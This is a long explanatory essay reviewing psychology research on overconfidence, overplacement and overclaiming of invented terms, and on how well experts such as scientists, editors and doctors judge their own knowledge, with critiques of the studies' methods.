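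If people are 50% confident in their ranking, the limit is 100% for the top half, so practically everyone can think they are probably above average. For the top 30%, the limit is 60%. The results of the German survey by Gabriel and Bitsch are well within the limits if respondents meant that their ranking was at least 50% likely to be right. About 70% of them put themselves in the top half, where the limit is 100%, and 3% put themselves in the top tenth, where it is 20%.

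The limit is much tighter for confident claims to belong to a small group. If only 5% of people have informed opinions on some subject, at most about 6% can rationally be 80% sure of being among them. Claims to belong to an epistemic elite are often of this kind, so Benoît and Dubra's argument is a weaker defense of them than of the ordinary belief that one is a good driver.

Some older results do exceed the limit. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, discuss a 1981 study in which Ola Svenson asked people to rank their own driving. Of his American subjects, 82.5% put themselves in the top 30% for skill. The limit in this case is 60%, so at least some were overplacing themselves, provided they meant what they said and were at least 50% sure of it. His Swedish subjects, 69% of whom put themselves above the midpoint, could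 all have been reasoning correctly.

Passing the test shows only that some perfectly rational population could have given the same answers, not that people reasoned well. The model also assumes that people know how skill is distributed and weigh their evidence properly. Drivers can hardly avoid noticing an accident, but someone judging their grasp of politics may rely on arguments they remember winning. If they remember mostly the wins, they would have to correct for that to stay rational.

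### Bets that look for real overplacement

Benoît and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people rate themselves more highly than the model allows. In one, 129 people saw sample questions from an easy test of logic and maths. Before taking it, they chose between winning $10 if they ranked high enough and winning $10 on a random draw with known odds.

| Bet on one's own score | Chance of winning the draw instead | Share who bet on themselves | Most who could rationally do so |
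|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 74% | 100% |
| Top half | 60% | 64.3% | 83.3% |
| Top 30% | 50% | 51.9% | 60% |

All three results are within the limit, but people's actual scores allowed a stricter check. If people bet on reaching the top 30% because they think their chance is at least 50%, at least half of them should get there, but only 32.8% did. A rational group would do that badly less than 1% of the time. About 30% of all test-takers reached the top 30%, so betting on oneself was almost useless as a predictor of getting there.

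The researchers had also told some participants that the test measured intelligence, and that intelligent people earn more and live longer. If wanting to be clever makes people overplace themselves, this group should have bet on themselves more often. They didn't, and they scored slightly worse. That counts a little against motivated overplacement, though most people probably want to do well on a test anyway.

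In the other experiment, 74 students estimated their chance of finishing in the top half, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. Their average estimate was 67%, when it should have been 50%, or at most 52% because of how the menu of answers worked. The 31 students who got all five practice questions right were well calibrated. They gave themselves a 71% chance, and 71% of them made it. The 36 who got three or four right gave themselves about the same chance, but only 39% made it.

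Benoît and colleagues say this result supports Kruger and Dunning, and it is better evidence than the original graph because it compares stated chances with what happened afterwards. But it needn't involve vanity, since four out of five feels like a good score to someone who doesn't know that 31 of the 74 students got five. In an earlier draft with only one experiment, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) could not reject the hypothesis that people were rational.

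People may also bet on themselves because they enjoy it. Overstating one's chance by 30 points in the second experiment cost little, less than 54 cents on average. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) reviews several attempts to measure this preference. In one, 65% of people bet on themselves rather than on someone else, and the researchers attributed more than half of the excess over 50% to a liking for control. In another, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli had people bet on their own performance whichever option they chose. Overplacement shrank, but 54% still expected to be in the top half.

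Protte also describes two experiments by Merkle and Weber, who asked people how likely they were to fall in each tenth or quarter of the population. This gives a full picture of people's beliefs about their rank. Merkle and Weber could rule out rational reasoning in four of six domains, with mixed results in the other two. So real overplacement seems to exist, but counting how many people call themselves above average is a poor way to measure it.

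### A replication with the opposite result

Protte's own study repeats a 2005 experiment by Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini, in which groups voted on whether to award a bonus to the top half on a vocabulary test or by rolling a die. When the test was hard and the bonus was real money, only 39% voted for the test, which suggested that people thought they were worse than average. In Protte's version, run online with German speakers and a test of word analogies, 74% of one group and 72% of another voted for the test.

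The difference may come from the hard–easy effect. Protte's participants got 12.8 of 20 questions right on average, while people who took the original hard test got about 7. But Protte's participants also rated their test harder than the original participants rated theirs, so he considers the reasons for the reversal largely unclear.

The 272 people in Protte's analysis predicted, on average, 13.9 correct answers for themselves and 13.0 for the group. They therefore overplaced themselves by about one question in 20, much less than the vote suggests. Votes also didn't closely match beliefs, since 41% of those who expected to do no better than average still voted for the test. When Protte asked for reasons, 26% of test voters said that rewarding merit was fair, and 17% wanted the result to depend on them and not on luck.

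Protte's data also pass the stricter check from the betting experiments, which requires at least half of the people who voted for the test to finish in the top half of their group. In his data 64% did, although he counted anyone exactly at the midpoint as a success.

### The trouble with subtracting

Researchers often measure overconfidence by subtracting a person's score from their self-rating, then look for what correlates with the difference. But the difference can be large because the rating is high or because the score is low. If two people both rate themselves at the 60th percentile, but one scores at the 10th and the other at the 90th, their measured overconfidence differs by 80 points even though their self-ratings are identical.

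In the imaginary population described earlier, with its correlation of 0.3 and no special deficit in the unskilled, overconfidence measured this way correlates at −0.59 with true standing. Anything that is associated with ignorance will therefore tend to be associated with "overconfidence" too.

In *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025) asked 593 American adults to judge whether 18 headlines about cancer were accurate, then to estimate how many they had got right and how they ranked against other Americans. The lowest-scoring quarter put themselves at the 60th percentile and the highest-scoring quarter at the 71st, which is the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern. But the typical person underestimated their number of correct answers by one. The researchers also left 130 of the 593 out of the ranking results because they said they didn't know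 how they ranked. If those were the more modest people, the published average percentile of 62 is too high for the whole group.

Lyons and colleagues also had records of the websites that participants visited over about four weeks. People who overplaced themselves more were more likely to visit health sites of low credibility. But when the researchers entered self-rating and actual performance separately, only performance predicted visits to these sites. People who were bad at spotting false headlines visited more of them, whatever they thought of their own ability, so the first result does not show that overconfidence leads people to bad sources. Belief in false claims about cancer was also related to performance but not to self-rating.

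This affects some survey findings about people who think most others are wrong. Hall and Raimi found a large gap between how much people high in belief superiority thought they knew and how much they knew when tested, but that gap could come mostly from low test scores. The finding by Light and colleagues is more robust, because opponents of the scientific consensus both claimed more understanding and scored worse.

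### Whether some people are simply overconfident

Critics of self-appointed elites often treat overconfidence as a character trait. Lawson, Larrick and Soll reported strong evidence in 2023 of stable differences in overconfidence between people, and Binnendyk and Pennycook concluded in 2024 that some people consistently overestimate their abilities.

Sceptics tested this on 381 American baseball fans, who predicted the results of games, solved pattern puzzles and guessed people's weights from photographs. If overconfidence were a trait, those who overrated themselves at one task should have done so at the others. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement, but 0.68 for overprecision. When 138 of the fans came back ten months later, each form of overconfidence correlated positively with its earlier value on the same kind of task, but none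 of these correlations was above 0.46, compared with 0.73 for narcissism. Narcissism had no consistent link with overestimation or overplacement, although one might expect such a link if general vanity were the cause.

The high correlation for overprecision shows only that people who give narrow estimates on one task give narrow estimates on another. The sceptics asked fans to estimate how everyone's scores were distributed, then compared the spread of each estimate with the true spread, which is the same for everyone. In a later study, the same researchers asked people how certain they were in several ways, including a rating scale, a bet and a range of likely scores. The average correlation between the answers was only 0.11.

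Subtraction is also a weakness of the low figures for the other two forms. The fans predicted games no better than chance, so their scores were mostly luck. Subtracting those scores from their self-ratings adds noise, which hides any consistency. Binnendyk and Pennycook object to subtracting accuracy in general for this reason. When the two camps worked together and measured confidence answer by answer, they found fairly high correlations between tasks.

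Fans' confidence was more consistent across tasks than their overconfidence. Those who expected to do well at one task tended to expect to do well at the others. A commentator who sounds sure about economics will therefore probably sound sure about medicine too. But whether he is overconfident about medicine depends on how much he knows about it, and his record in economics is a weak guide to that.

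## Experiments on feeling expert and claiming knowledge of things that do not exist

Some researchers avoid the trouble with subtracting scores from self-ratings by asking people about things that don't exist. They mix invented terms, such as "pre-rated stocks," into a list of real ones, such as "inflation," and ask how familiar each term is. Anyone who claims to know an invented term must be wrong, and psychologists call this overclaiming.

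Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, mentions an early study in which up to one in five consumers had opinions on imaginary products. Psychologists originally thought of overclaiming as vanity, according to Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), in *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*. They mixed real physics terms, such as "photons" and "centripetal force", with fakes such as "plates of parallax", and took claims of high familiarity with the fakes as a sign that a person was talking themselves up.

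### Feeling expert about finance

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) looked for a link between overclaiming and self-perceived expertise in five studies with 570 people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes one study in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 finance terms. Twelve were real, such as "home equity", and the researchers had invented the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, even after the researchers accounted for how much people really knew.

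The Irish Times' *Your Money* reports that 93% of participants claimed knowledge of at least one of the three made-up terms. That figure probably includes people who claimed only slight familiarity. Any taxpayer has seen the words in "fixed-rate deduction", and vaguely recognizing the phrase is hardly a boast. The link between self-rated knowledge and these claims is therefore more informative than the total.

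The link between feeling expert and overclaiming remained when the researchers controlled for how confident people were in their general knowledge. They checked this because a person who picks high numbers on every scale would rate himself an expert and also claim to know the fakes. The link was also specific to the subject. People who felt they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology, and the same was true of philosophy and literature. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge* explains, someone who feels expert about computers but not about Renaissance art will overclaim about computers. The baseball fans' confidence carried over from one task to another, but overclaiming also seems to depend on how people see themselves in the particular subject.

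### Honest mistakes and showing off

People might claim to know made-up terms to look clever. To test this, the researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms on a biology list would be made up. (The fakes included "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual".) The warning should make anyone trying to impress more careful, because claiming to know a fake term would make them look foolish. If self-declared experts overclaim more because they are showing off, the warning should have brought them closer to everyone else.

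According to Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think*, the warning reduced overclaiming in general but left its link with self-rated knowledge unchanged. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning took this as a sign that the link doesn't come from people managing the impression they make. Most self-declared experts who claimed to know the fakes were probably sincerely mistaken.

The groups were small, however, so the study could have missed a moderate amount of showing off. If the correlation between felt expertise and overclaiming was 0.5 among 49 people who got no warning, it would have had to fall to about 0.14 in the warned group for the difference to be statistically significant. The general drop in overclaiming is also ambiguous, because some people may have stopped bluffing while others may have searched their memories more carefully.

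Sincerity doesn't rule out a motive either, since people who want to think well of themselves can sincerely believe what flatters them. The warning is relevant only to the wish to impress others.

Keller and colleagues tested whether people with vain characters overclaim more, as they should if vanity is the main cause. They asked 168 people, mostly students, to rate their familiarity with a list of mathematical concepts, some of them nonexistent, and to complete questionnaires on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). A link with narcissism would have suggested self-flattery, one with Machiavellianism a calculated attempt to impress the questioner, and one with psychopathy impulsiveness. Overclaiming was related to people's confidence that they could solve maths problems, but not to any of the three traits or to willingness to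 take risks.

Keller and colleagues' study of 168 people could easily have missed a weak link between narcissism and overclaiming. They cite an online study of over 1,500 people that found a correlation of 0.12, which their own study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting. But a correlation of that size would account for less than 2% of the variation in overclaiming, and another series of studies, with 1,300 people, found no meaningful link between overclaiming and a trait related to narcissism. A vain personality therefore explains very little overclaiming. A modest person might still want to think he knows the subject he has spent his life on well, and a personality questionnaire would not detect that.

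Habits of self-presentation may matter more than personality. Keller and colleagues describe a study of school pupils in eight English-speaking countries in which overclaiming was more common among boys and among pupils from better-off families. North Americans overclaimed more than Europeans, with Australians and New Zealanders in between. A boy who grew up expected to sound confident may claim to know a fake theorem without being especially vain.

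### Why an honest person would claim a fake

In the last of the 2015 studies, the researchers changed how knowledgeable participants felt. They randomly assigned them to take an easy quiz on famous US cities, a hard quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher than the other two groups. Everyone then rated their familiarity with a list of places, a few of them invented. All three groups recognized the real places, such as Philadelphia, but the easy-quiz group claimed more knowledge of the invented ones than the others did.

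The quiz is unlikely to have taught anyone much about American geography, so its effect is good evidence that feeling expert can itself cause overclaiming. There is also little reason to think that people in the easy-quiz group had a stronger wish to look knowledgeable than people in the other groups. But an easy quiz may also put people in a good mood or lead them to expect that the next places will be famous too. One of the fake places, Cashmere, Oregon, was a poor choice because there is a real Cashmere in neighbouring Washington, and some people who claimed to know the fake one may have been thinking of the real town.

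Fradera says the researchers suspected that people rely on a "feeling of knowing", a general sense of having seen something before. Invented terms like "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" seem somewhat familiar because they resemble real words like "metabolic" and "retrograde". People then have to decide what the feeling means, and it is reasonable for them to consider how much they know about the subject.

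Suppose two students both find a biology term faintly familiar. Terms they have met before give them this feeling 60% of the time, and terms they have never met give it to them 20% of the time. The first student thinks she has met 80% of the terms in biology. By the rules of probability, she should be 92% sure that she has met this one:

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.92

The second student thinks he has met only 30% of the terms, so the same feeling should make him 56% sure. Both students are reasoning correctly, without wishful thinking. But if the first student overestimates how much biology she knows, that error will affect her judgment of each new term she meets.

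In later work, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning changed this starting belief by changing the other terms on the list. According to OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the research, people were more likely to say they knew invented finance terms, such as "reversed index", when they saw them beside well-known terms like "bond" and "debt" than beside obscure ones like "hurdle rate". Across seven studies, the researchers found support for the idea that people recognize the real terms, infer that they know the subject, and then infer that they must know the fake terms too. Bluffing is a difficult explanation to support here, because someone who wants to seem knowledgeable has at least as much reason to bluff when they recognize hardly anything on the list.

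The same thing could happen to someone who follows the news. If he already knows the people and events in most of the stories he reads, he will keep getting evidence that he is well informed. He may then assume he also understands subjects he has never looked into, such as how a central bank sets interest rates.

### Being expert and feeling expert

According to Fradera's headline, experts are especially prone to overclaiming, but the 2015 studies showed this only for people who felt expert. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, the same researchers, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who know more about a subject overclaim less, while people who think they know more overclaim more. They found further support for the benefit of real knowledge by comparing experts with novices in medicine and developmental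 psychology, and by manipulating people's expertise in an experiment.

People who know more also tend to feel more expert, and the two have opposite effects on overclaiming. If two people get the same score on a finance test, the one who rates her knowledge higher will probably claim to know more of the made-up terms. Among people who call themselves experts, those who do well on the test will probably claim fewer. Atir and colleagues found that real knowledge reduces overclaiming most among people who feel highly expert, who are also the most inclined to overclaim. So among people who consider themselves informed, those who are right should be less prone to overclaiming.

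The protection is modest, though. Malina (2025), in *WSB's Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, reports that about 39% of physicians in one study claimed to know at least one nonexistent medical term. This figure can't be compared directly with the 93% in the finance study, because the result depends on how many fake terms the list contains, how plausible they are, and how little familiarity a person can report and still be counted as claiming knowledge.

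The 2024 research also found that knowledgeable people judge what they know more automatically. A chemist may see "ultra-lipid" and know at once that he has never come across it. A novice may recall that lipids are fats, imagine what an "ultra" one might be and end up feeling that he has heard of it. Atir and colleagues suggest that less knowledgeable people may come to find a term falsely familiar by thinking about it. If so, telling people to reflect more carefully on what they know won't always help.

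### What a little training does

In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) found that a beginner's course can make people overclaim more. The knowledge they gain should reduce overclaiming, but the course also makes them feel more expert, and that effect can be stronger. Students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with invented finance terms than students from a different class did, and were more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even though the researchers gave them incentives. The same happened with a class on psychology and law, whose students were still overclaiming more two years later.

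Students choose their classes, so those who took finance may already have differed from the others. In two further experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to a short training on GPS or on another topic, as if preparing them for a consulting job. The GPS group claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training had not covered, even after the researchers controlled for their scores on a test of it.

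Atir and Dunning attribute these results partly to the feeling of expertise and partly to what the students had learned. Someone who knows what annualized returns and credit are can work out a sensible meaning for "annualized credit". Someone with no training can't do this and has to admit, correctly, that the term means nothing to him.

This seems to conflict with Jansa, Ringsmuth and Smith's finding that a semester of civic education narrowed the gap between confidence and knowledge. The two results can both be true if a course makes people better at judging how well they know the material it covers but worse at noticing when a question falls outside it. A student might leave a civics class able to judge how well she understands Congress but overestimating how well she understands trade policy.

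Much briefer instruction can also make people overconfident. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026), 86 students at an American college diagnosed imaginary patients. They saw three sets of symptoms for each patient, one set at a time, and after each set they chose one of four illnesses and said how sure they were. One group had no help, another studied a sheet of illnesses and their symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout. In a second experiment, the same students could choose whether to see more symptoms.

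| Group | Overconfidence, first experiment | Overconfidence, second experiment | Asked for more after first symptoms | Asked for more after second symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 16 points | 19 points | 60% | 45% |
| Sheet for five minutes | 33 points | 31 points | 42% | 33% |
| Sheet throughout | 6 points | 12 points | 60% | 61% |

The overconfidence figures are averages over the three stages. The five-minute group was the most overconfident both times and the least interested in learning more.

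The subtraction problem also affects the first experiment. The five-minute group was about 9 points less accurate than the group with no sheet and about 7 points more confident, so more than half of the difference in overconfidence came from worse diagnoses. The second experiment is better evidence because accuracy was similar in all three groups, so the difference came from confidence.

The students who kept the sheet could look things up, but that didn't make them experts, as Hong and colleagues' comparison implies. They were no more accurate than the group without a sheet, and in the first experiment they were less confident. The sheet may have reminded them how many illnesses begin with a fever and a cough. It also gave them a reason to ask for more symptoms, since they could look them up. The comparison between students who had no sheet and those who had one for five minutes is fairer,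 and it suggests that a brief read can make people more confident without making them more accurate. But the sample was small, and the researchers registered their hypotheses only after they had collected the data.

### Whether feeling expert closes people's minds

Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) argue in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* that people who feel expert listen less to others, which could keep them from correcting their mistakes. Their "earned dogmatism" hypothesis is that society allows experts to be dogmatic, so people who come to feel expert also feel entitled to close their minds. They reported support for it in six experiments. In one, according to Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 people took either an easy or a difficult test of general knowledge, and the researchers then measured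 how open-minded they were. The easy test was meant to make people feel expert, as the easy geography quiz had.

The experiments measured openness with a questionnaire, so they show only what people say about their own openness. Two of the researchers, Erika Price and Chase Wilson, answered questions on Reddit as Open-Minded_Experts (2015), in *Science AMA Series*, where a reader objected that they had not tested whether people who feel expert actually think in a more biased way. Price replied that the questionnaire predicts related outcomes, such as warmth towards minority groups, and that behaviour is much harder to measure in large online samples. That is a fair practical reason, but the objection is still valid, because someone who has just done well on a test might say she has no need to listen to other views and then listen to them anyway.

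Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments and reported in 2018 that the effect appeared only with some of the ways of making people feel expert. If feeling expert makes people closed-minded, any method that produces the feeling should have that effect, so this result is a problem for the hypothesis. Perhaps some methods produced a stronger feeling, or the ones that worked also changed something else, such as what people thought the researchers wanted to hear. The evidence for earned dogmatism is therefore weaker than the evidence linking felt expertise to overclaiming, a link that the original researchers, at least, have found many times.

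Price and Wilson said that closed-mindedness is sometimes reasonable, and that experts may have earned some of it by hearing all the usual counterarguments and by being right more often than other people. An astronomer who won't debate whether the Earth orbits the Moon is closed-minded by their definition, but her refusal is reasonable because the debate would waste her time. But someone who only feels expert will feel just as entitled to be closed-minded, without having earned it.

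### Explaining how something works

If feeling expert makes people listen less, it might help to make them feel ignorant. To do this, psychologists ask people to rate how well they understand something, such as a toilet or a trade policy, then to explain step by step how it works, and then to rate their understanding again. People usually give a lower rating the second time, although nobody has told them they got anything wrong. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called people's initial overestimate of their understanding the "illusion of explanatory depth".

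One explanation is that people confuse knowing who understands a thing with understanding it themselves. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found in 2016 that people claim to understand a phenomenon better when told that experts fully understand it. A man who knows that economists have worked out the effects of tariffs may feel that he understands them fairly well too, until someone asks him to explain them.

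Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, used this method to test whether people who had just discovered their ignorance would give more weight to economists. In five studies, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a statement, such as that trade with China makes most Americans better off. They then learned what a group of 100 people thought and rated the statement again. Some were told that the group were economists, and others were told that the same opinions came from members of the public.

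The table shows how far people moved towards the group's view, depending on what they had done beforehand.

| Study | Task beforehand | Shift towards economists | Shift towards the public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trade with China) | None | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1 (gold standard) | None | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 2 | Explain the effects of trade with China | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Explain the effects of trade with China | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
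| 3 | Explain how recycling works | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 4 | Explain how the issue works | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Explain why they hold their view | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 4 | Explain how a helicopter takes off | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 5 | Copy out a text | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 5 | Explain how the issue works | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In the first study, economists' opinions didn't change people's views detectably more than the public's did. People who said they trusted economists weren't swayed by them any more than other people were. In the next three studies, after people had tried to explain something, economists clearly had more influence than the public. Explaining recycling or helicopters worked as well as explaining the economic issue, so Meyers and colleagues think the task gives people a general feeling of ignorance.

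The evidence that explaining caused the change is weaker than this suggests. The researchers included the "why" task in the fourth study as a comparison that would not expose people's ignorance to them, but it had the same effect as the other tasks. When they had the answers coded, they found that people given the "why" and "how" tasks had written much the same things. Only the fifth study randomly assigned people either to explain something or to do a task that should reveal nothing about their knowledge. In that study, explaining made no detectable difference.

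Meyers and colleagues then pooled all five studies. On trade with China, people who had explained something moved 0.30 points towards economists and 0.12 towards the public, while people who had not explained anything moved 0.20 towards economists and 0.21 towards the public. The researchers say the result also holds across all the issues. But most of this comparison is between people who took part in different studies, who may have differed in ways unrelated to explaining. After the third study, the researchers had urged caution about a similar comparison, partly because they hadn't registered the studies in advance.

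The first study was also small, with about 100 people hearing from each source. On the gold standard, they favoured economists by 0.18 points, about as much as people in the fourth study did after explaining something. People may therefore give economists somewhat more weight even when nothing has lowered their confidence, and explaining may add only a little to that.

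## Tests of trained experts in their own fields

Someone with a doctorate in climate science has a better case for calling herself informed about the climate than someone who merely feels expert, because trained experts generally know more about their subject than laypeople do. It is less clear how well experts can tell which of their own beliefs are wrong. If an expert sounds equally sure of everything, people who rely on her can't tell from her confidence when she might be mistaken.

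### Right more often, but surer when wrong

Suppose an expert and a layperson each answer 100 multiple-choice questions and say how sure they are of every answer.

| | Expert | Layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 80% | 50% |
| Average confidence when right | 90% | 70% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 85% | 60% |
| Average confidence overall | 89% | 65% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 15 points |
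| Separation | 5 points | 10 points |

The expert knows more than the layperson and is less overconfident, but she is 85% sure of her wrong answers, while he is 60% sure of his. Separation, a measure associated with the psychologist J. Frank Yates, is a person's average confidence when right minus their average confidence when wrong, and hers is half as large as his.

Her lower overconfidence also comes entirely from getting more answers right. If she had got only half right, like the layperson, and kept her confidence levels, she would have been overconfident by 37.5 points.

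The meteorologist Allan Murphy devised another measure, resolution. It involves grouping answers by stated confidence and checking how far the accuracy of each group is from the person's overall accuracy:

Resolution = average over all answers of (share right at that level of confidence − share right overall)²

Suppose the expert was 95% sure of 60 answers and got 54 right, and was 80% sure of the other 40 and got 26 right. Her resolution is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.80)², or 0.015. Suppose the layperson was 80% sure of 50 answers and got 33 right, and was 50% sure of the other 50 and got 17 right. His resolution is about 0.026, which is better than hers because it is higher.

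However, resolution can't exceed the share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones, so the maximum is 0.16 for her and 0.25 for him. Each of them reaches about a tenth of their own maximum. Comparing resolution directly therefore puts people who get most answers right at a disadvantage.

### Climate, statistics and investing

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) used both measures to compare experts with nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investing. Dinerstein (2024) describes the method in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, an article for the American Council on Science and Health, a US advocacy group. The researchers identified experts by title or degree, recruited nonexperts online, and asked both groups questions about the field. One climate question was whether the average air temperature had risen by about 3.1°C in the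 past 100 years (it has risen by little more than 1°C). One investing question was how much of their $500 an investor has left if they borrow another $500, buy $1,000 of stock, and the stock falls by half (nothing).

The experts were less overconfident overall than the nonexperts and more confident in their correct answers. But their resolution tended to be as low as the nonexperts', and they were at least as confident in their wrong answers. Han and Dunning conclude that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know". According to Dinerstein, defining experts by years of experience instead of titles and degrees made no difference.

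The John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, says the experts may have been less overconfident because they got more answers right. Dinerstein reports that once the researchers accounted for the difficulty of the questions, the experts lost their advantage in calibration and were more overconfident than the nonexperts. This fits the hard–easy effect, since experts find most questions in their field easy. Experts still know more, which helps anyone who asks them an ordinary question, but their confidence is a worse guide to whether they are right on questions that even they find hard.

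The finding about resolution is less damaging than it seems if the experts got well over half the answers right, because the highest resolution they could have reached was then lower. Their confidence in wrong answers is more worrying, but it needn't come from vanity. One of the statistics questions was whether p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) has a 3% chance of being true. It actually means that a result at least this extreme would turn up 3% of the time if the null hypothesis were true. A psychologist who learned the wrong definition as a student may have used it for twenty years and will answer "true" with confidence, whereas a layperson who has never heard of p-values will make the same mistake but know he is guessing.

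This may also explain why real knowledge makes people less likely to claim they know invented terms, as Atir and colleagues found, but doesn't make them doubt their wrong answers. A chemist can more easily notice that she has never seen a term than that something she learned is false.

Dinerstein mentions that exams may be another cause. They reward right answers and often don't penalize wrong ones, so students learn to show what they know and not to admit what they don't. He also suggests hubris. The tests he describes can't distinguish between these causes.

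Extra confidence isn't always a fault, either. Heidelberg University's *Trusting Our Own Knowledge* describes an earlier comparison in which about 200 scientists were surer of their answers to questions about climate change than German citizens were. One of the researchers, Helen Fischer, argues that people can use their knowledge confidently only if they trust it. A scientist who is right but sounds as if she is guessing also misleads her audience.

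### Reputation among colleagues

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well reputation among colleagues predicts accuracy. They studied 123 people, from relative novices to people with decades of experience, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand on subjects such as biosecurity, public health and frog biology. After brief introductions, participants privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they and the others would do on questions about the subject. They then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew, saw each other's answers and estimated again, in most cases after a discussion.

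People's ratings of themselves agreed closely with their colleagues' ratings of them (a correlation of 0.85). The agreement was strong even at workshops where most participants were strangers and had heard only about a minute on each person's career. Most people rated themselves slightly lower than their colleagues did, which suggests that vanity was not the main influence, although more senior people were less modest. People seem to have judged themselves largely as they judged everyone else, by experience and other visible credentials.

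These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between colleagues' ratings and accuracy ranged from -0.22 to 0.39 in the first round and from -0.12 to 0.47 in the second, where a positive value means that highly rated people were more accurate. None was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

That is a little stronger than their data support. With only 13 to 25 people at a workshop, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant, and so few questions give only a rough measure of accuracy. Averaged across the six workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, the correlation between colleagues' ratings and accuracy is about 0.19 in the first round and 0.18 in the second, both just short of significance. So reputation is probably related to accuracy, but much less than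 the participants assumed. The researchers give no separate figure for self-ratings, but these followed the colleagues' ratings so closely that they are unlikely to have predicted accuracy much better.

Average accuracy improved in the second round at all six workshops. In that round, the group's average answer was about as accurate as the answers of its best-regarded member, or more accurate, although at one workshop that person slightly beat the group. At the frog workshop, highly rated people did slightly worse than others at first but better in the second round, mainly because several of the most experienced participants, whose first answers hadn't shown their useful knowledge, improved a great deal.

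A later exercise in natural resource management gave somewhat similar results. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) reports no clear differences in accuracy or calibration among 76 participants by title, age or employer. But the 54 who had published at least one technical report or research paper seemed to be better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. Some credentials may therefore predict calibration better than others.

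### Editors judging research ideas

Many expert judgments, such as an editor's view of whether a paper is important, have no agreed answer to check them against. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, studied 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals. Each read short descriptions of eight research ideas from published papers, without the methods, results or authors' names, and placed each idea in one of four quality tiers. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that published the paper.

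The editors were right 36% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. Across all 384 ratings, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.056, too small to distinguish from zero. Familiarity with the topic didn't predict correctness either.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a journal's standing is only a proxy for the quality of an idea. An editor who recognized a good paper in a minor journal would count as wrong. Combining everyone's ratings can also hide a relationship, because one editor's 3 may mean the same as another's 5. Like other general ratings, a five-point scale can't show whether anyone was overconfident.

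The researchers also trained language models on the publication record, and the best got 59% right. The models tended to be more confident when they were right. The descriptions therefore contained some clues to where a paper had appeared and which cases were easier, but the editors' confidence hardly reflected them. Junior researchers did little better than the editors at knowing when they were right. Among 174 of them, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.095, which was statistically detectable only because they gave 2,530 ratings.

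### Doctors judging their own competence

Doctors in the United States have to keep training throughout their careers, and they mostly decide for themselves where they are weak. A doctor who misjudges her weaknesses may study the wrong things. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviews studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with outside assessments. In HealthDay's *Doctors Often Overestimate Their Expertise*, Davis says that doctors misjudged their competence in two-thirds of the 17 studies. According to the article, the tasks at which doctors thought they were very skilled included injecting joints and detecting signs of sexual abuse.

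In *How Can I Know What I Don't Know?*, Eva, Cunnington and colleagues call the poor correlation between self-ratings and other measures of performance a "ubiquitous finding". But a poor correlation doesn't show that doctors overrate themselves, since it would also appear if good doctors were too modest. Some of the mismatch may also come from errors in the outside assessments.

Rating one's general competence also differs from judging a particular case. A doctor may overrate her skill at joint injections and still notice that a patient's knee is unusual and call a colleague. That matters more to the patient than whether she rates her average skill accurately.

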